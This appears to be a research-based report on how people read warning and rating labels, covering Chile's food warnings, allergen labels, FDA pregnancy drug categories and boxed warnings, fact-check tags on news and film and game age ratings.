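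The benefit is only 8% of what shoppers would gain from knowing the exact sugar and calorie content of every cereal. That is a slightly unfair standard, because the exact figures were already on the back of the packet and shoppers evidently hadn't absorbed them. But it shows how much shoppers can still get wrong after seeing the warnings.

The best threshold also depends on whether producers react. In a simpler version of the model, where shoppers are mistaken only about sugar, the warning is most informative at 16.5 grams per 100 grams. When producers can change their recipes, the best threshold falls to 8.5 grams, and the gain is 20% larger than at 16.5. For example, a cereal with 12 grams of sugar has no warning under the higher threshold, so its producer has no reason to change it. Under the lower one, the producer can avoid the warning by removing 3.5 grams. If the threshold were too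 low, few producers could meet it and nearly every box would have the same warning. Chile's final limit of 10 grams is close to the model's 8.5, although it applies to all solid foods, not just cereal.

When producers reformulate products to fall just under a threshold, they also change what the absence of a warning means. In the model, reformulation raises the average sugar content of cereals without warnings, because the reformulated cereals are sweeter than the ones already in that group. The researchers assume that shoppers don't notice this, and their interviews in Chile support the assumption. A shopper who takes "no warning" to mean "well below the limit" becomes more mistaken as more producers aim for 22 grams.

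A sugar tax avoids this problem because it rises with every gram of sugar. In the model, the best tax cuts sugar consumption by 31% more than the warnings do, but its benefit to consumers is 29.5% smaller, partly because people who already knew what they were buying also pay it. The tax does better if the main problem is self-control or the cost to public health care, since a warning has little effect on someone who already knows that a cereal is sugary and eats it anyway.

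### The rest of the supermarket

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to everything the same customers bought. Sugar per dollar spent fell 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell 6%, from 488 to 457. These figures only compare purchases before and after the law, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no unaffected shoppers as a comparison group. However, the drop was sharp and lasted for the nearly two years of data that followed.

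Shoppers switched between products of the same kind, but did not move from unhealthy kinds of food to healthy ones. For instance, cereal made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law. The amount of switching varied widely. Relative sales of products with warnings fell by about a quarter for cereal and about 10% for soft drinks, but hardly changed for burgers and sweets.

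Barahona and colleagues attribute the difference between cereal and soft drinks mainly to what people already knew. Beliefs about the sugar in soft drinks had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual amounts, since almost everyone can tell a diet drink from an ordinary one. But this explanation rests on only two kinds of food, which also differ in other ways. Soft drinks have either a lot of sugar or almost none, while cereals cover the whole range, so a cereal buyer can more easily find something similar without a warning.

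Producers' reactions varied even more. Of the products above the sugar limit, they brought nearly all the yogurts below it but only about 5% of the cookies. Cheap sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt or juice without much change in taste. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When the limits tightened, producers of liquids mostly reformulated to meet them, while most of the reformulation among solid foods was in yogurts that the law counts as solid.

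A producer might avoid one warning by adding more of another ingredient. The researchers report little evidence of this. But in their data, among solid foods that dropped below the sugar limit, average sodium rose by 206 milligrams per 100 grams, about a quarter of the first sodium limit.

For most of what people bought, the warnings could not help them choose between similar products. Nearly all products had warnings in categories that made up 16% of spending, such as chocolate, and almost none did in categories that made up another 43%, such as packaged fruit and salads. Two chocolate bars could carry the same warning even if one had much more sugar. The difference between categories was of little use either, since shoppers rarely switch from chocolate to salad because of a label.

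Separate limits for each kind of food could fix this, for example by marking the worst half of chocolate bars. Chilean legislators considered the idea and rejected it because shoppers might conclude that a chocolate bar without a warning was healthier than a cereal with one. They would also have had to decide which category each product belongs to. Their worry was reasonable, but they could have measured the drawback of a single limit in advance by counting how many products in each category would fall on either side of it.

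The limits also don't depend on how much people eat or drink. A sauce with 25 grams of sugar per 100 grams exceeded the first limit, although a 10-gram spoonful contains 2.5 grams. A soft drink with 5.9 grams per 100 ml was just under the limit for liquids, but a 330 ml can contains 19.5 grams.

### Traffic lights, letters and the American box

Graded labels let shoppers compare products in a category even when all of them would fall on the same side of a single limit. Britain's voluntary traffic-light labels rate each nutrient red, amber or green, and Nutri-Score, which began in France, gives the whole product a letter from A to E.

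Dubois and colleagues tested Nutri-Score and three other graded labels in 60 French supermarkets, in a trial published in 2021. Nutri-Score did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%. But sales of the other products hardly changed, and the overall nutritional quality of the labelled foods that people bought improved by only 2.5%. The labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies, so laboratory estimates for any food label should be reduced substantially.

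That trial did not include a binary warning label. A meta-analysis by Song and colleagues from the same year found that colour-coded labels were better at encouraging healthy purchases and warnings were better at discouraging unhealthy ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found that food labels of all kinds reduced energy intake by about 7%, with no clear difference between types. The evidence doesn't show that labels with more grades are always better, and a government that mainly wants people to avoid the worst products has a fair case for warnings.

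The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graded labels in *Food Labeling Front of Package Nutrition Information* (2025), partly to help people who know little about nutrition. A compact box on the front of most packaged foods would give the percentage of the recommended daily limit in one serving for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars, and rate each "Low", "Med" or "High". According to *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency decided against a scheme similar to Chile's that would flag only high levels. In its own experiment, the FDA found that a black-and-white box with percentages was the best at helping people identify healthier foods. The French trial is a reason to expect smaller effects in shops.

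The rule is still not final. *OMB Releases Spring 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory Actions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, listed it for May 2026. That date passed, and *Summer So Far* (2026), a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, listed it among the rules the government still planned to issue. In Covington's *FDA Releases Its Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables and Guidance Agenda* (2026), the FDA describes wide public support for a label on the front of packets but disagreement about its design. Mayne, a former FDA official, wrote in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (December 3, 2026) that finishing the rule should be a top priority.

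The government's draft definition of ultra-processed food, a competing idea published a day earlier, prompted her article. The definition covers products with certain additives, such as artificial colours and sweeteners. It is for research only, but ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that it could lead to warnings on packets.

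Such a warning would be either present or absent, like Chile's, but the property that triggers it would be much less closely tied to harm. Mayne points out that the definition would include a yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre found naturally in citrus fruit, even though studies associate yogurt with a lower risk of chronic disease. The research on ultra-processed food is also about whole diets, not single products. The health department itself says it has not decided that these foods are harmful. Mayne expects courts to be sceptical of a compulsory warning on that basis, since the American constitution limits what the government can force companies to print.

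### "May contain nuts"

Chile's warnings helped people who were wrong about a food's nutritional content, which a laboratory can measure once for everyone. But a trace of peanut in a biscuit is harmless to most people and can kill a few, so even with a perfect measurement of the biscuit, an allergic shopper would not know whether she can eat it.

Producers print "may contain" warnings, known as precautionary allergen labels, when an allergen that isn't an ingredient might get into a product, for instance from a shared machine. These warnings are voluntary in the United States and the European Union, and no general rule sets how much allergen should trigger one.

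In 2021 an expert panel of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recommended reference doses for food allergens, at which it expects no more than about 5% of people with the allergy to react. The dose is 2 milligrams of protein for peanut, about a hundredth of a nut, and 200 milligrams for shrimp. Hourihane and colleagues had earlier given 378 children with peanut allergy a single dose of 1.5 milligrams of peanut protein. Eight of them, or 2.1%, had clear reactions, all mild.

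To turn a dose into a limit for a product, a regulator has to assume a portion size. A dose of 2 milligrams of peanut protein gives a limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram for a 50-gram portion of biscuit, but 10 milligrams per kilogram for a 200-gram ready meal. The dose a person can tolerate also changes from day to day. Dua and colleagues found in 2019 that exercise and lack of sleep each lowered it by about 45% in adults with peanut allergy.

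When Ford and colleagues tested American foods for egg, milk and peanut in 2010, they detected these allergens in 5.3% of products with a precautionary warning and 1.9% of those without. Products with a warning were riskier, but about 19 out of 20 contained no detectable amount. An allergic person who ignores the warning will usually come to no harm, and may conclude that it is safe to ignore.

Many shoppers ignore allergen warnings, depending on the wording. In a study published in 2017, Marchisotto and colleagues surveyed 6,684 people in the United States and Canada who had a food allergy or bought food for someone who did. Only 11% bought products that "may contain" the allergen, but 40% bought products "manufactured in a facility that also processes" it. These shoppers were treating the two phrases as grades of risk, but no rule requires producers to use them that way, and a factory with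 a serious contamination problem can choose the milder phrase.

The FAO/WHO experts recommended that producers use a single wording for precautionary allergen warnings, and only when the amount of allergen could exceed the reference dose. They also suggested that packets show whether anyone had assessed the risk, since a packet with no warning may come from a careful factory or from one that never checked. In 2024 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted new rules for allergens used as ingredients but sent its draft guidance on precautionary labels back for more work.

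A warning tied to the reference dose would be a great improvement, but it would still have only two values, so it would not suit everyone with the allergy. Someone whose supervised hospital test showed that she reacts only above 100 milligrams of peanut protein would avoid many foods unnecessarily, even allowing for days when she reacts to less. Someone who reacts to 1 milligram could not assume that food without a warning was safe. Both could use a figure for the most peanut protein a portion is likely to contain if they know their own limit, but many allergic people have never had theirs measured.

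## Why did drug regulators drop letter categories and some boxed warnings?

Doctors should be better able than shoppers to use a detailed label. The FDA relied on this in 2014, when it required manufacturers to replace the letters that summed up each prescription drug's risk in pregnancy with written descriptions of the evidence. Doctors' reactions are a useful test of whether longer labels lead to better decisions.

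### Five letters

The FDA introduced the letter categories in 1979, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), the FDA's proposal to abolish the categories, gives their definitions.

| Letter | Drugs in the category |
|---|---|
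| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk to the fetus |
| B | No harm in animals and no good studies in women; or harm in animals, but no risk in good studies of women |
| C | Harm in animals and no good studies in women, but the benefit may justify the risk; or no studies in either |
| D | Evidence of harm to human fetuses, but the benefit may justify the risk |
| X | Evidence of harm in animals or humans, and the risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

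The five letter categories gave more detail than a binary label. Their main fault was mixing the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk, which could make a little-studied drug look safer than a well-studied one.

Suppose a widely used drug raises the rate of major birth defects from 3% to 3.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 53,000 pregnancies with the drug and 53,000 without it. If they detected the increase, there would be evidence of harm in humans, and the drug would get a D. Now suppose a new drug triples the rate to 9%. A study with about 240 pregnancies in each group would probably detect the increase, but if nobody had done one and the drug had not harmed animals, it would get a B.

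Manufacturers had to print standard advice with each letter, but this advice was the same for every drug in categories A and B and for drugs in category C with no studies at all. All of these drugs were to be used in pregnancy "only if clearly needed".

Categories D and X also depended on what the drug was for. An epilepsy drug might be in D and an acne drug in X even if they were equally dangerous to a fetus. Birth control pills were in X mainly because a pregnant woman has no use for them. About half of American pregnancies were unplanned, so many women had already taken a drug when they found out they were pregnant. They needed to know how likely the drug was to have done harm, and some were deciding whether to end the pregnancy. An X was a poor guide to that decision because it could reflect a lack of benefit more than a high risk.

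Category C caused the most confusion. The FDA found that it contained more than 60% of products with a letter, including drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and drugs that nobody had tested. Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and morphine were both in C. *Expect to See Pregnancy Letter Ratings Removed from Drug Labels*, from Pharmacy Technician's Letter, notes that pregnant women should usually avoid drugs like naproxen, but that doctors often recommend opioids like morphine for severe pain. *Autoimmune bullous diseases in pregnancy*, a review of treatments for blistering skin diseases, considers many category C drugs good choices in pregnancy, partly because results in rodents often do not apply to humans.

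### What replaced the letters

FDA explained in its final rule, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), that doctors relied heavily on the letters, misread them as grades with risk rising steadily from A to X, and assumed that drugs with the same letter were equally risky. In interviews with 54 health care providers in 2009, researchers found that many used almost nothing on the label except the letter, and often looked it up in another source without seeing the label.

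The FDA tried several replacement category systems on drugs whose risks were already known, but none separated the drugs reliably. Its 2008 proposal still included standard phrases such as "low", "moderate" and "high" likelihood of increased risk, but the final rule dropped those too. The agency argued that the decision to take a drug during pregnancy depends on too many other things, such as how ill the woman is, how her illness affects the fetus and what other treatments she could take.

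Eleven of the public comments on the proposal supported removing the letters, while 16 asked the FDA to keep them or create another standard scheme. Many of those 16 wanted both a letter and the new text. The FDA refused, but it kept one binary label. If pregnant women should never take a drug, the manufacturer must state this at the start of the risk summary and again in the highlights at the top of the full label.

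The new pregnancy section begins with contact details for any registry that tracks pregnancies exposed to the drug. It then summarizes the risks, gives advice for treatment, and presents the data. A separate section covers breastfeeding, and another covers fertility, contraception and pregnancy testing.

The summary must give the usual rates of birth defects and miscarriage, and must state when there are no human data. If a drug appears to increase a risk, the manufacturer must compare treated women with untreated women who have the same illness, where such figures exist. Suppose 5% of babies have a birth defect when their mothers take an epilepsy drug, compared with 3% of all babies. If the rate for untreated women with epilepsy is 4%, the drug accounts for only one of the two extra percentage points.

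The FDA put the cost of the change at $66.8 million over ten years, using a 7% discount rate. It did not estimate the benefits because it had no information about how the new labels would affect prescribing or patients' health. Drugs approved before June 30, 2001 had to drop their letter by June 2018 but did not have to adopt the new format (Whyte, 2016, *FDA Implements New Labeling for Medications Used During Pregnancy and Lactation*). Doctors therefore did not necessarily get a better explanation of those drugs' risks when the letter was removed.

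### Did doctors read the new text?

Many doctors did not know about the change. In January 2018, two and a half years after the rule took effect, Namazy, Chambers and colleagues surveyed American allergists for *Clinicians' Perspective of the New Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule (PLLR)* (2020). Of those who responded, 46% knew that text had replaced the letters, and 95% still used the letters to make prescribing decisions. Only 184 of the 1,500 doctors they contacted completed the survey, so the percentages may be quite different for allergists in general.

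The allergists also read a sample label for an invented asthma drug. Human trials had produced too little data to judge its risk, but it had not harmed monkeys at up to about 30 times the human exposure. The label also stated that poorly controlled asthma raises the risk of premature birth, low birth weight and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure. Under the old definitions the drug would have been a B, a letter that did not reflect the danger of leaving asthma untreated. Of the respondents, 71% found the information about background and disease risks helpful, but 68% did not find the text concise.

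*Physicians' Perspective of the New PLLR*, a set of slides by Namazy apparently based on the first 126 replies to the same survey, gives less favourable results. After reading the label, 63% were unsure whether they would prescribe the drug, and 62% found the text unhelpful compared with the letters. Uncertainty may be the right response to a drug hardly tested in pregnant women, but a doctor still has to treat the patient's asthma. One respondent expected the new labels to lead to fewer prescriptions for pregnant women.

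An experiment supports that prediction. MDedge's *The effect of removing pregnancy drug category labeling* (2018) reports that Robinson and colleagues gave 162 prescribers four short cases, each about a pregnant woman and a drug approved for her condition. All the prescribers received detailed information in the new format, and a randomly chosen group also saw the old letter. MDedge reports that this group was more willing to prescribe in all four cases, and that the difference was statistically significant for categories B and C after adjustment for other factors.

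Since both groups had the same text, the experiment shows the effect of adding a letter to it. Prescribers who also saw a C were more willing to prescribe, although the letter should have told them almost nothing new. The familiar letter may have reassured them or spared them from drawing their own conclusion. The extra caution without letters could harm women who need treatment, but the researchers measured only what prescribers said they would do.

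A survey of 321 American obstetricians in 2019 found a larger gap. After reading excerpts from vaccine leaflets with the names removed, 88% would recommend a vaccine described in the old format, compared with 46% for the new format. Most of the excerpts came from leaflets for flu and whooping cough vaccines, which American health authorities recommend in every pregnancy, so hesitating to recommend those would be a mistake. But one was a live vaccine that pregnant women should not have, so the format may explain only part of the gap. The effect on real patients may be small, because 70% of the obstetricians did not normally read the leaflets and most relied on professional bodies.

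The FDA's own advisers also criticized the new wording as ambiguous and complex, and suggested graphics or rating scales to show how strong the evidence was, according to Citeline's *Pregnancy Labeling Needs Clearer, More Consistent Language, US FDA Panel Says*. In *Medications and pregnancy*, an Australian interview study, most pharmacists wanted to keep letter categories, either alone or with text.

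### A short conclusion with the evidence below it

Results are better when readers get both a simple rating and a detailed explanation. The German website Embryotox gives each drug a colour and a detailed fact sheet. In *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care*, 50% of 14,562 users considered a drug less risky after reading its fact sheet, and 16% considered it riskier.

How the fact sheets changed readers' estimates of the risk depended on the drug. For drugs with a green label, which are the preferred treatments, 58% of readers lowered their estimate and about 9% raised it. For drugs with a red label, which are known to harm the fetus, 43% raised it and about 26% lowered it. The readers had chosen to visit the site and reported their own change of mind, and most were patients, so busy doctors might react differently. About 47% of the physicians did not change their view.

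The FDA has tested a similar combination for breastfeeding. Its *Healthcare Providers' Use of a Concise Summary to Prescribe for Lactating Patients* describes a 2024 study in which 113 doctors, pharmacists and other providers discussed labels for invented products in focus groups. Each label had a short headline and summary above the full text.

Many participants made a decision from the summary and changed it after reading further. Several would not have prescribed an antidepressant with the headline "Potential safety concerns have been identified". After they read about the only human study, which covered 20 mothers, most preferred to weigh the risks and benefits for each patient. Another drug had the headline "No safety concerns have been identified" but no studies in breastfeeding women, which worried some participants. Several felt more confident about using it after reading that its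 ingredient is already present in healthy mothers and babies.

The study used group discussions of imaginary products, without the full label, and few participants normally consulted drug labels about breastfeeding. Still, it suggests that the FDA went too far in removing every short summary. Busy doctors will find a summary somewhere, and one printed next to the evidence is easier to correct than a remembered letter. Restoring the old letters would be a poor choice, but a separate rating for the strength of the evidence would avoid their worst fault.

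No label format can make up for missing research. According to *Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption*, only 2.8% of the labels for 290 medicines approved between 2010 and 2019 contained human data on breastfeeding. Some of the doctors' frustration may therefore be with the lack of evidence rather than the label format, and Namazy's survey could not separate the two.

### Antidepressants and young people

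A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest warning, printed in a black box at the top of a drug's label. Like the age warning on a toy, it is either present or absent, but it can specify whom it applies to. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA first warned in October 2003 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It required a boxed warning in 2005 and extended it to adults up to age 24 in 2007.

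The evidence for the warning came from randomised trials. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes an analysis of 23 trials in which experts classified reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour without knowing who had taken the drug. The odds of such an event were 1.71 times as high with an antidepressant as with a placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* cites another analysis, which found a relative risk of 1.95. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but participants saw doctors regularly and most trials excluded people who were already suicidal, so ordinary patients may face different risks.

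The FDA wanted its boxed warning on antidepressants to make doctors watch young patients more closely. In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and reviewed the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts more often, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and that suicide deaths and poisonings with psychotropic drugs (those that affect the mind) then rose markedly. In HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* (2024), Soumerai recommends replacing the boxed warning with a routine one or removing it.

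The best-known single study, *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), used records from 11 American health plans for 2000 to 2010, covering 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. Managed Healthcare Executive (2014) reports that antidepressant use by young people fell by 24% to 31% after the warnings. Suicide attempts rose at the same time, but completed suicides did not change in any age group. The study and the later review are not fully independent, since Lu and Soumerai co-wrote both.

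The main weakness of Lu and colleagues' study is that it used poisonings with psychotropic drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. In PsychiatryOnline (2014), Olfson objects that most attempts by young people do not involve such drugs and most such poisonings are not suicide attempts. Accidental poisonings from stimulants had also risen sharply, which could have produced the same trend without any effect from the warning. This is also a serious problem for Soumerai's review, which uses poisonings the same way, but it does not affect the figures for suicide deaths.

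Spielmans and colleagues add that antidepressant use in Lu's data changed by less than one percentage point. This could still be consistent with the larger figure, since a 30% fall would be 0.75 percentage points if 2.5% of teenagers took antidepressants. But such a small change makes it harder to believe that lost treatment caused a large rise in suicidal behaviour across all teenagers, most of whom would never have taken the drugs.

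Spielmans and colleagues also criticise an influential 2007 study in which Gibbons and colleagues blamed the boxed warning for a rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. They object that the FDA announced the box only in October 2004 and that the suicide rate hardly changed in 2005. The objection about the announcement date is weaker than it looks, because the FDA's public warnings had begun a year earlier. Spielmans and colleagues also point out that youth suicides later rose along with prescriptions, but this too is only a correlation. In their commentary *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise the review by Spielmans and colleagues but note that the available data are mostly correlational. Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the box.

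According to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*, overall use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, rose in Britain after similar warnings and fell only slightly in the Netherlands. These totals include adults, so they could hide a fall among teenagers, but they suggest that a warning does not always reduce a drug's use.

The trials are good evidence that the risk is real, and the later studies are weaker evidence that the boxed warning did more harm than good. Both could be true, because the warning may prevent harm if doctors respond by seeing patients every week but cause it if they leave depression untreated. The lack of evidence that doctors monitored patients more closely is therefore a strong reason to revise the warning, even for someone who doubts the poisoning figures.

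### Hormone therapy after menopause

In November 2025 the FDA announced that it was removing most of the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy, including the parts about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining for products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body.

The old warning was based largely on the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial programme. In 2002 its researchers reported about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease each year for every 10,000 women who took oestrogen with a progestin. But the women in the trial were 63 on average, while many women who want treatment for hot flushes are around 50.

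In 2007 Rossouw and colleagues divided the women in the programme's two hormone trials by time since menopause. Among women less than ten years past menopause, hormones were associated with six fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 women a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those at least 20 years past it, hormones were associated with 17 more cases. The warning about heart disease therefore overstated the risk for many women considering treatment. The increase in strokes, however, did not clearly depend on age or time since menopause.

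The boxed warning also covered low-dose vaginal oestrogen, although very little of it reaches the bloodstream and the trials had tested only tablets. Many specialists had long wanted the FDA to remove the warning from those products. Removing it from tablets and patches was more controversial. Critics objected that the FDA had relied on a panel it had picked itself instead of a formal advisory committee, and that officials had overstated the long-term benefits for the heart and brain.

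The FDA now advises women who want whole-body treatment to start before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. This advice accounts for context much better than the old box did, but doctors have to read past the box to find it. A doctor who checks only the box for a 75-year-old patient will no longer see a warning about heart disease, although the 2007 analysis found the clearest increase in risk among women her age.

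## How do people read age ratings, warning tags and the items left untagged?

A doctor who finds no boxed warning on a drug may take that as a sign that it is safe. Readers of other labels draw similar conclusions from a missing warning, and many also reduce a graded scale to "good" and "bad". Psychologists have measured both habits, but mostly with star ratings and political headlines instead of safety labels.

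### Two bins

In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) ran six studies, with 1,851 people in total, on how people sum up evidence of varying strength. In one study, 605 people each read 17 claims about a topic, such as a new medication's effect on hunger, and then rated their overall impression. One claim might be that scientists had found the medication made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely.

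The ratings followed what the researchers call the imbalance score, the number of claims pointing one way minus the number pointing the other way, regardless of their strength. Suppose someone reads nine claims that a drug doubles the chance of hunger and eight that it cuts the chance to a quarter. The imbalance score is +1, so someone who only counts claims will conclude that the drug slightly raises the chance of hunger. But the eight claimed reductions are much stronger, and the geometric mean of all 17 effects is a fall of about 25%.

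People treated other kinds of data the same way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*. The imbalance score influenced how they read bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, evaluated menu prices, and decided which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. They gave a factory just above the middle of the range much the same weight as one far above it.

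People also tend to treat five-level ratings somewhat as if they had fewer levels. Fisher, Newman and Dhar report in *Seeing Stars* (2018) that shoppers distinguish four and five stars from one and two, but don't distinguish enough between four and five or between one and two. Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, asked people to judge ten products or services from charts of their customer ratings. Ratings of three, four and five stars had similarly positive effects, while one star had a very negative effect. But the average rating still predicted people's judgments best, so they had not ignored the finer scale altogether.

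Fisher and Keil's participants divided scales into two bins at a midpoint, either one marked on the scale or one they inferred. This would do little harm if the midpoint matched each reader's own cut-off, but it doesn't depend on what a particular reader stands to lose. Suppose a chatbot gets three stars if 1% of its answers are harmful, four if 0.1% are, and five if 0.01% are. A hospital that needs five stars but reads three or more as "good" learns no more from the rating than it would from the word "safe".

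These experiments are only indirect evidence about safety labels, because most of them asked people to combine many pieces of information. Someone comparing two fridges reads only two figures, and American consumers learned more from exact energy costs than from star ratings. Graded nutrition labels have also modestly changed what people buy. A finer scale can therefore still be useful, but its designer should probably mark which level suits which use.

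### Headlines without a tag

After the 2016 American presidential election, Facebook began tagging some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers could never check them all, because inventing a story is much easier than checking one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) examined how the tags affected belief in untagged stories.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no tags, while a second group saw the "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of tagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings rose slightly for untagged false headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229, and for true headlines, from 0.530 to 0.542.

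The second study used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants were willing to share political content on social media. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, and asked which ones they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on the headlines that fact-checkers had confirmed.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
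|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a "FALSE" stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a "TRUE" stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps greatly reduced sharing of the headlines that had them, but increased sharing of the false headlines that didn't. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase the implied truth effect. They attribute it to readers taking a missing warning to mean that someone has checked the headline and found it true. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants said they had assumed this, although the instructions had explained that unchecked headlines would also have no stamp.

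Trusting untagged headlines more is not irrational. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers check a share c of them without making mistakes. All the true headlines stay untagged, but only 1 − c of the false ones do, so the probability that an untagged headline is true is

1 / (1 + (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c).

With c = 0.75, as in the second study, an unstamped headline has an 80% probability of being true. Each person in the middle group saw 20 unstamped headlines, 16 of them true. Readers were right to trust the unstamped headlines as a whole, but the four false ones also gained credibility.

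Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends on how many false headlines have one. In the second study, three quarters did, and average sharing of false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If only a tenth had warnings, and the effects on headlines with and without them stayed the same, average sharing would rise by about 4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, average sharing would stay the same if about a third of false headlines had warnings.

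That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. Readers who know that fact-checkers get to few headlines have little reason to infer anything from a missing tag. If c is 3%, the formula gives a probability of 51%, up from 50%. The participants were also paid online workers making hypothetical choices. In another experiment, neither Facebook's "Disputed" tag nor a stronger "Rated false" tag changed how accurate people considered the untagged headlines. That experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the first study, so it doesn't refute the finding, but it does suggest that faint tags have little influence on what people think of untagged items.

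The researchers added the "TRUE" stamps as a remedy. If fact-checkers stamp both the true and the false headlines they have checked, a headline without a stamp is unchecked, and the probability that it is true returns to 50%. The "TRUE" stamps reduced sharing of unstamped false headlines to 26.9%, slightly below the control group, and only 16% of participants thought someone had verified the unstamped headlines.

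But sharing of true headlines that nobody had checked fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. Safety labels could have the same drawback. If a store marks browser add-ons as "safe", "unsafe" or "not checked", users will be less likely to mistake an unchecked add-on for a safe one, but they may also avoid a good one whose developer can't afford the check. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a tool that can read someone's passwords.

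### How films and games get their ratings

Most films in American cinemas have a rating, so parents rarely have to guess what a missing rating means. An age rating is also a conditional label, because it specifies which children it applies to.

| Scheme | Who decides | Age steps | What parents get besides the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| American film ratings | A board of parents | G, PG, PG-13, R (under 17 only with an adult), NC-17 (nobody 17 or under) | A short reason, such as "for intense violence" |
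| ESRB, American game ratings | Trained raters, or an automated questionnaire for many downloads | Everyone, 10, 13, 17, 18 | Descriptions of the content, and notices about purchases and contact with other players |
| PEGI, European game ratings | Examiners who check the publisher's answers to a questionnaire | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 | Symbols for violence, bad language, gambling and other content |

The film scheme is voluntary and belongs to the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large studios. Its raters must have a child between five and 15 when they join (MPA, *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts*, 2026). They watch each film in full and choose the rating they think most American parents would give it. Filmmakers who disagree can appeal. The MPA itself reports that over 90% of parents find the ratings helpful.

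Some of the thresholds are precise. A film that uses one of the harsher sexual swear words once, as an exclamation, must be rated at least PG-13. A second use normally raises the rating to R, unless two thirds of the raters agree that most parents would accept a PG-13. PG-13 is only advice, and a ten-year-old can legally buy a ticket.

Game raters can't see everything a player might do. For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends the ESRB (Entertainment Software Rating Board) a video that includes the most extreme content. The raters therefore depend on the publisher's honesty, which the board enforces with fines and checks after release.

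The reasons printed beside an age rating may be more useful to parents than the age itself. One family may object to swearing and another to violence, and neither can learn from a "13" rating which of the two a film contains. Bushman and Cantor (2003) combined American opinion polls and found that parents strongly preferred ratings that described the content to ratings that gave only an age.

### Drift and forbidden fruit

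The content a rating covers can change while the rating stays the same. Thompson and Yokota (2004) compared films from 1992 to 2003 and found that later films contained more violence, sex or swearing than earlier films with the same rating, though which of these increased depended on the rating. Bushman and colleagues (2013) counted violent scenes in 945 of the most popular films since 1950. By 2012, gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, soon after the rating began, and was at least as common as in R-rated films.

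These counts may overstate the change, because they include shootouts with robots, whereas raters also consider how bloody and realistic a scene is. The drift may also be appropriate, since raters try to match the views of today's parents and should loosen the standard if those views become looser. But a father who remembers the PG-13 films of 1985 will misjudge a new one. Studios also have a reason to make films as violent as a PG-13 allows, much as Chilean producers aimed just below the sugar limit, because an R shuts out unaccompanied teenagers.

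A restrictive rating might also make a film more attractive to the children it is meant to protect. In a second meta-analysis, Bushman and Cantor found that such ratings tended to put off young children but attract older ones, especially boys. Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) gave 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of invented video games with different PEGI labels. A higher age limit or a violence symbol made the games more appealing in every age group, even among seven- and eight-year-olds. But Gosselt and colleagues (2012) found no such effect in experiments with Dutch children and adolescents.

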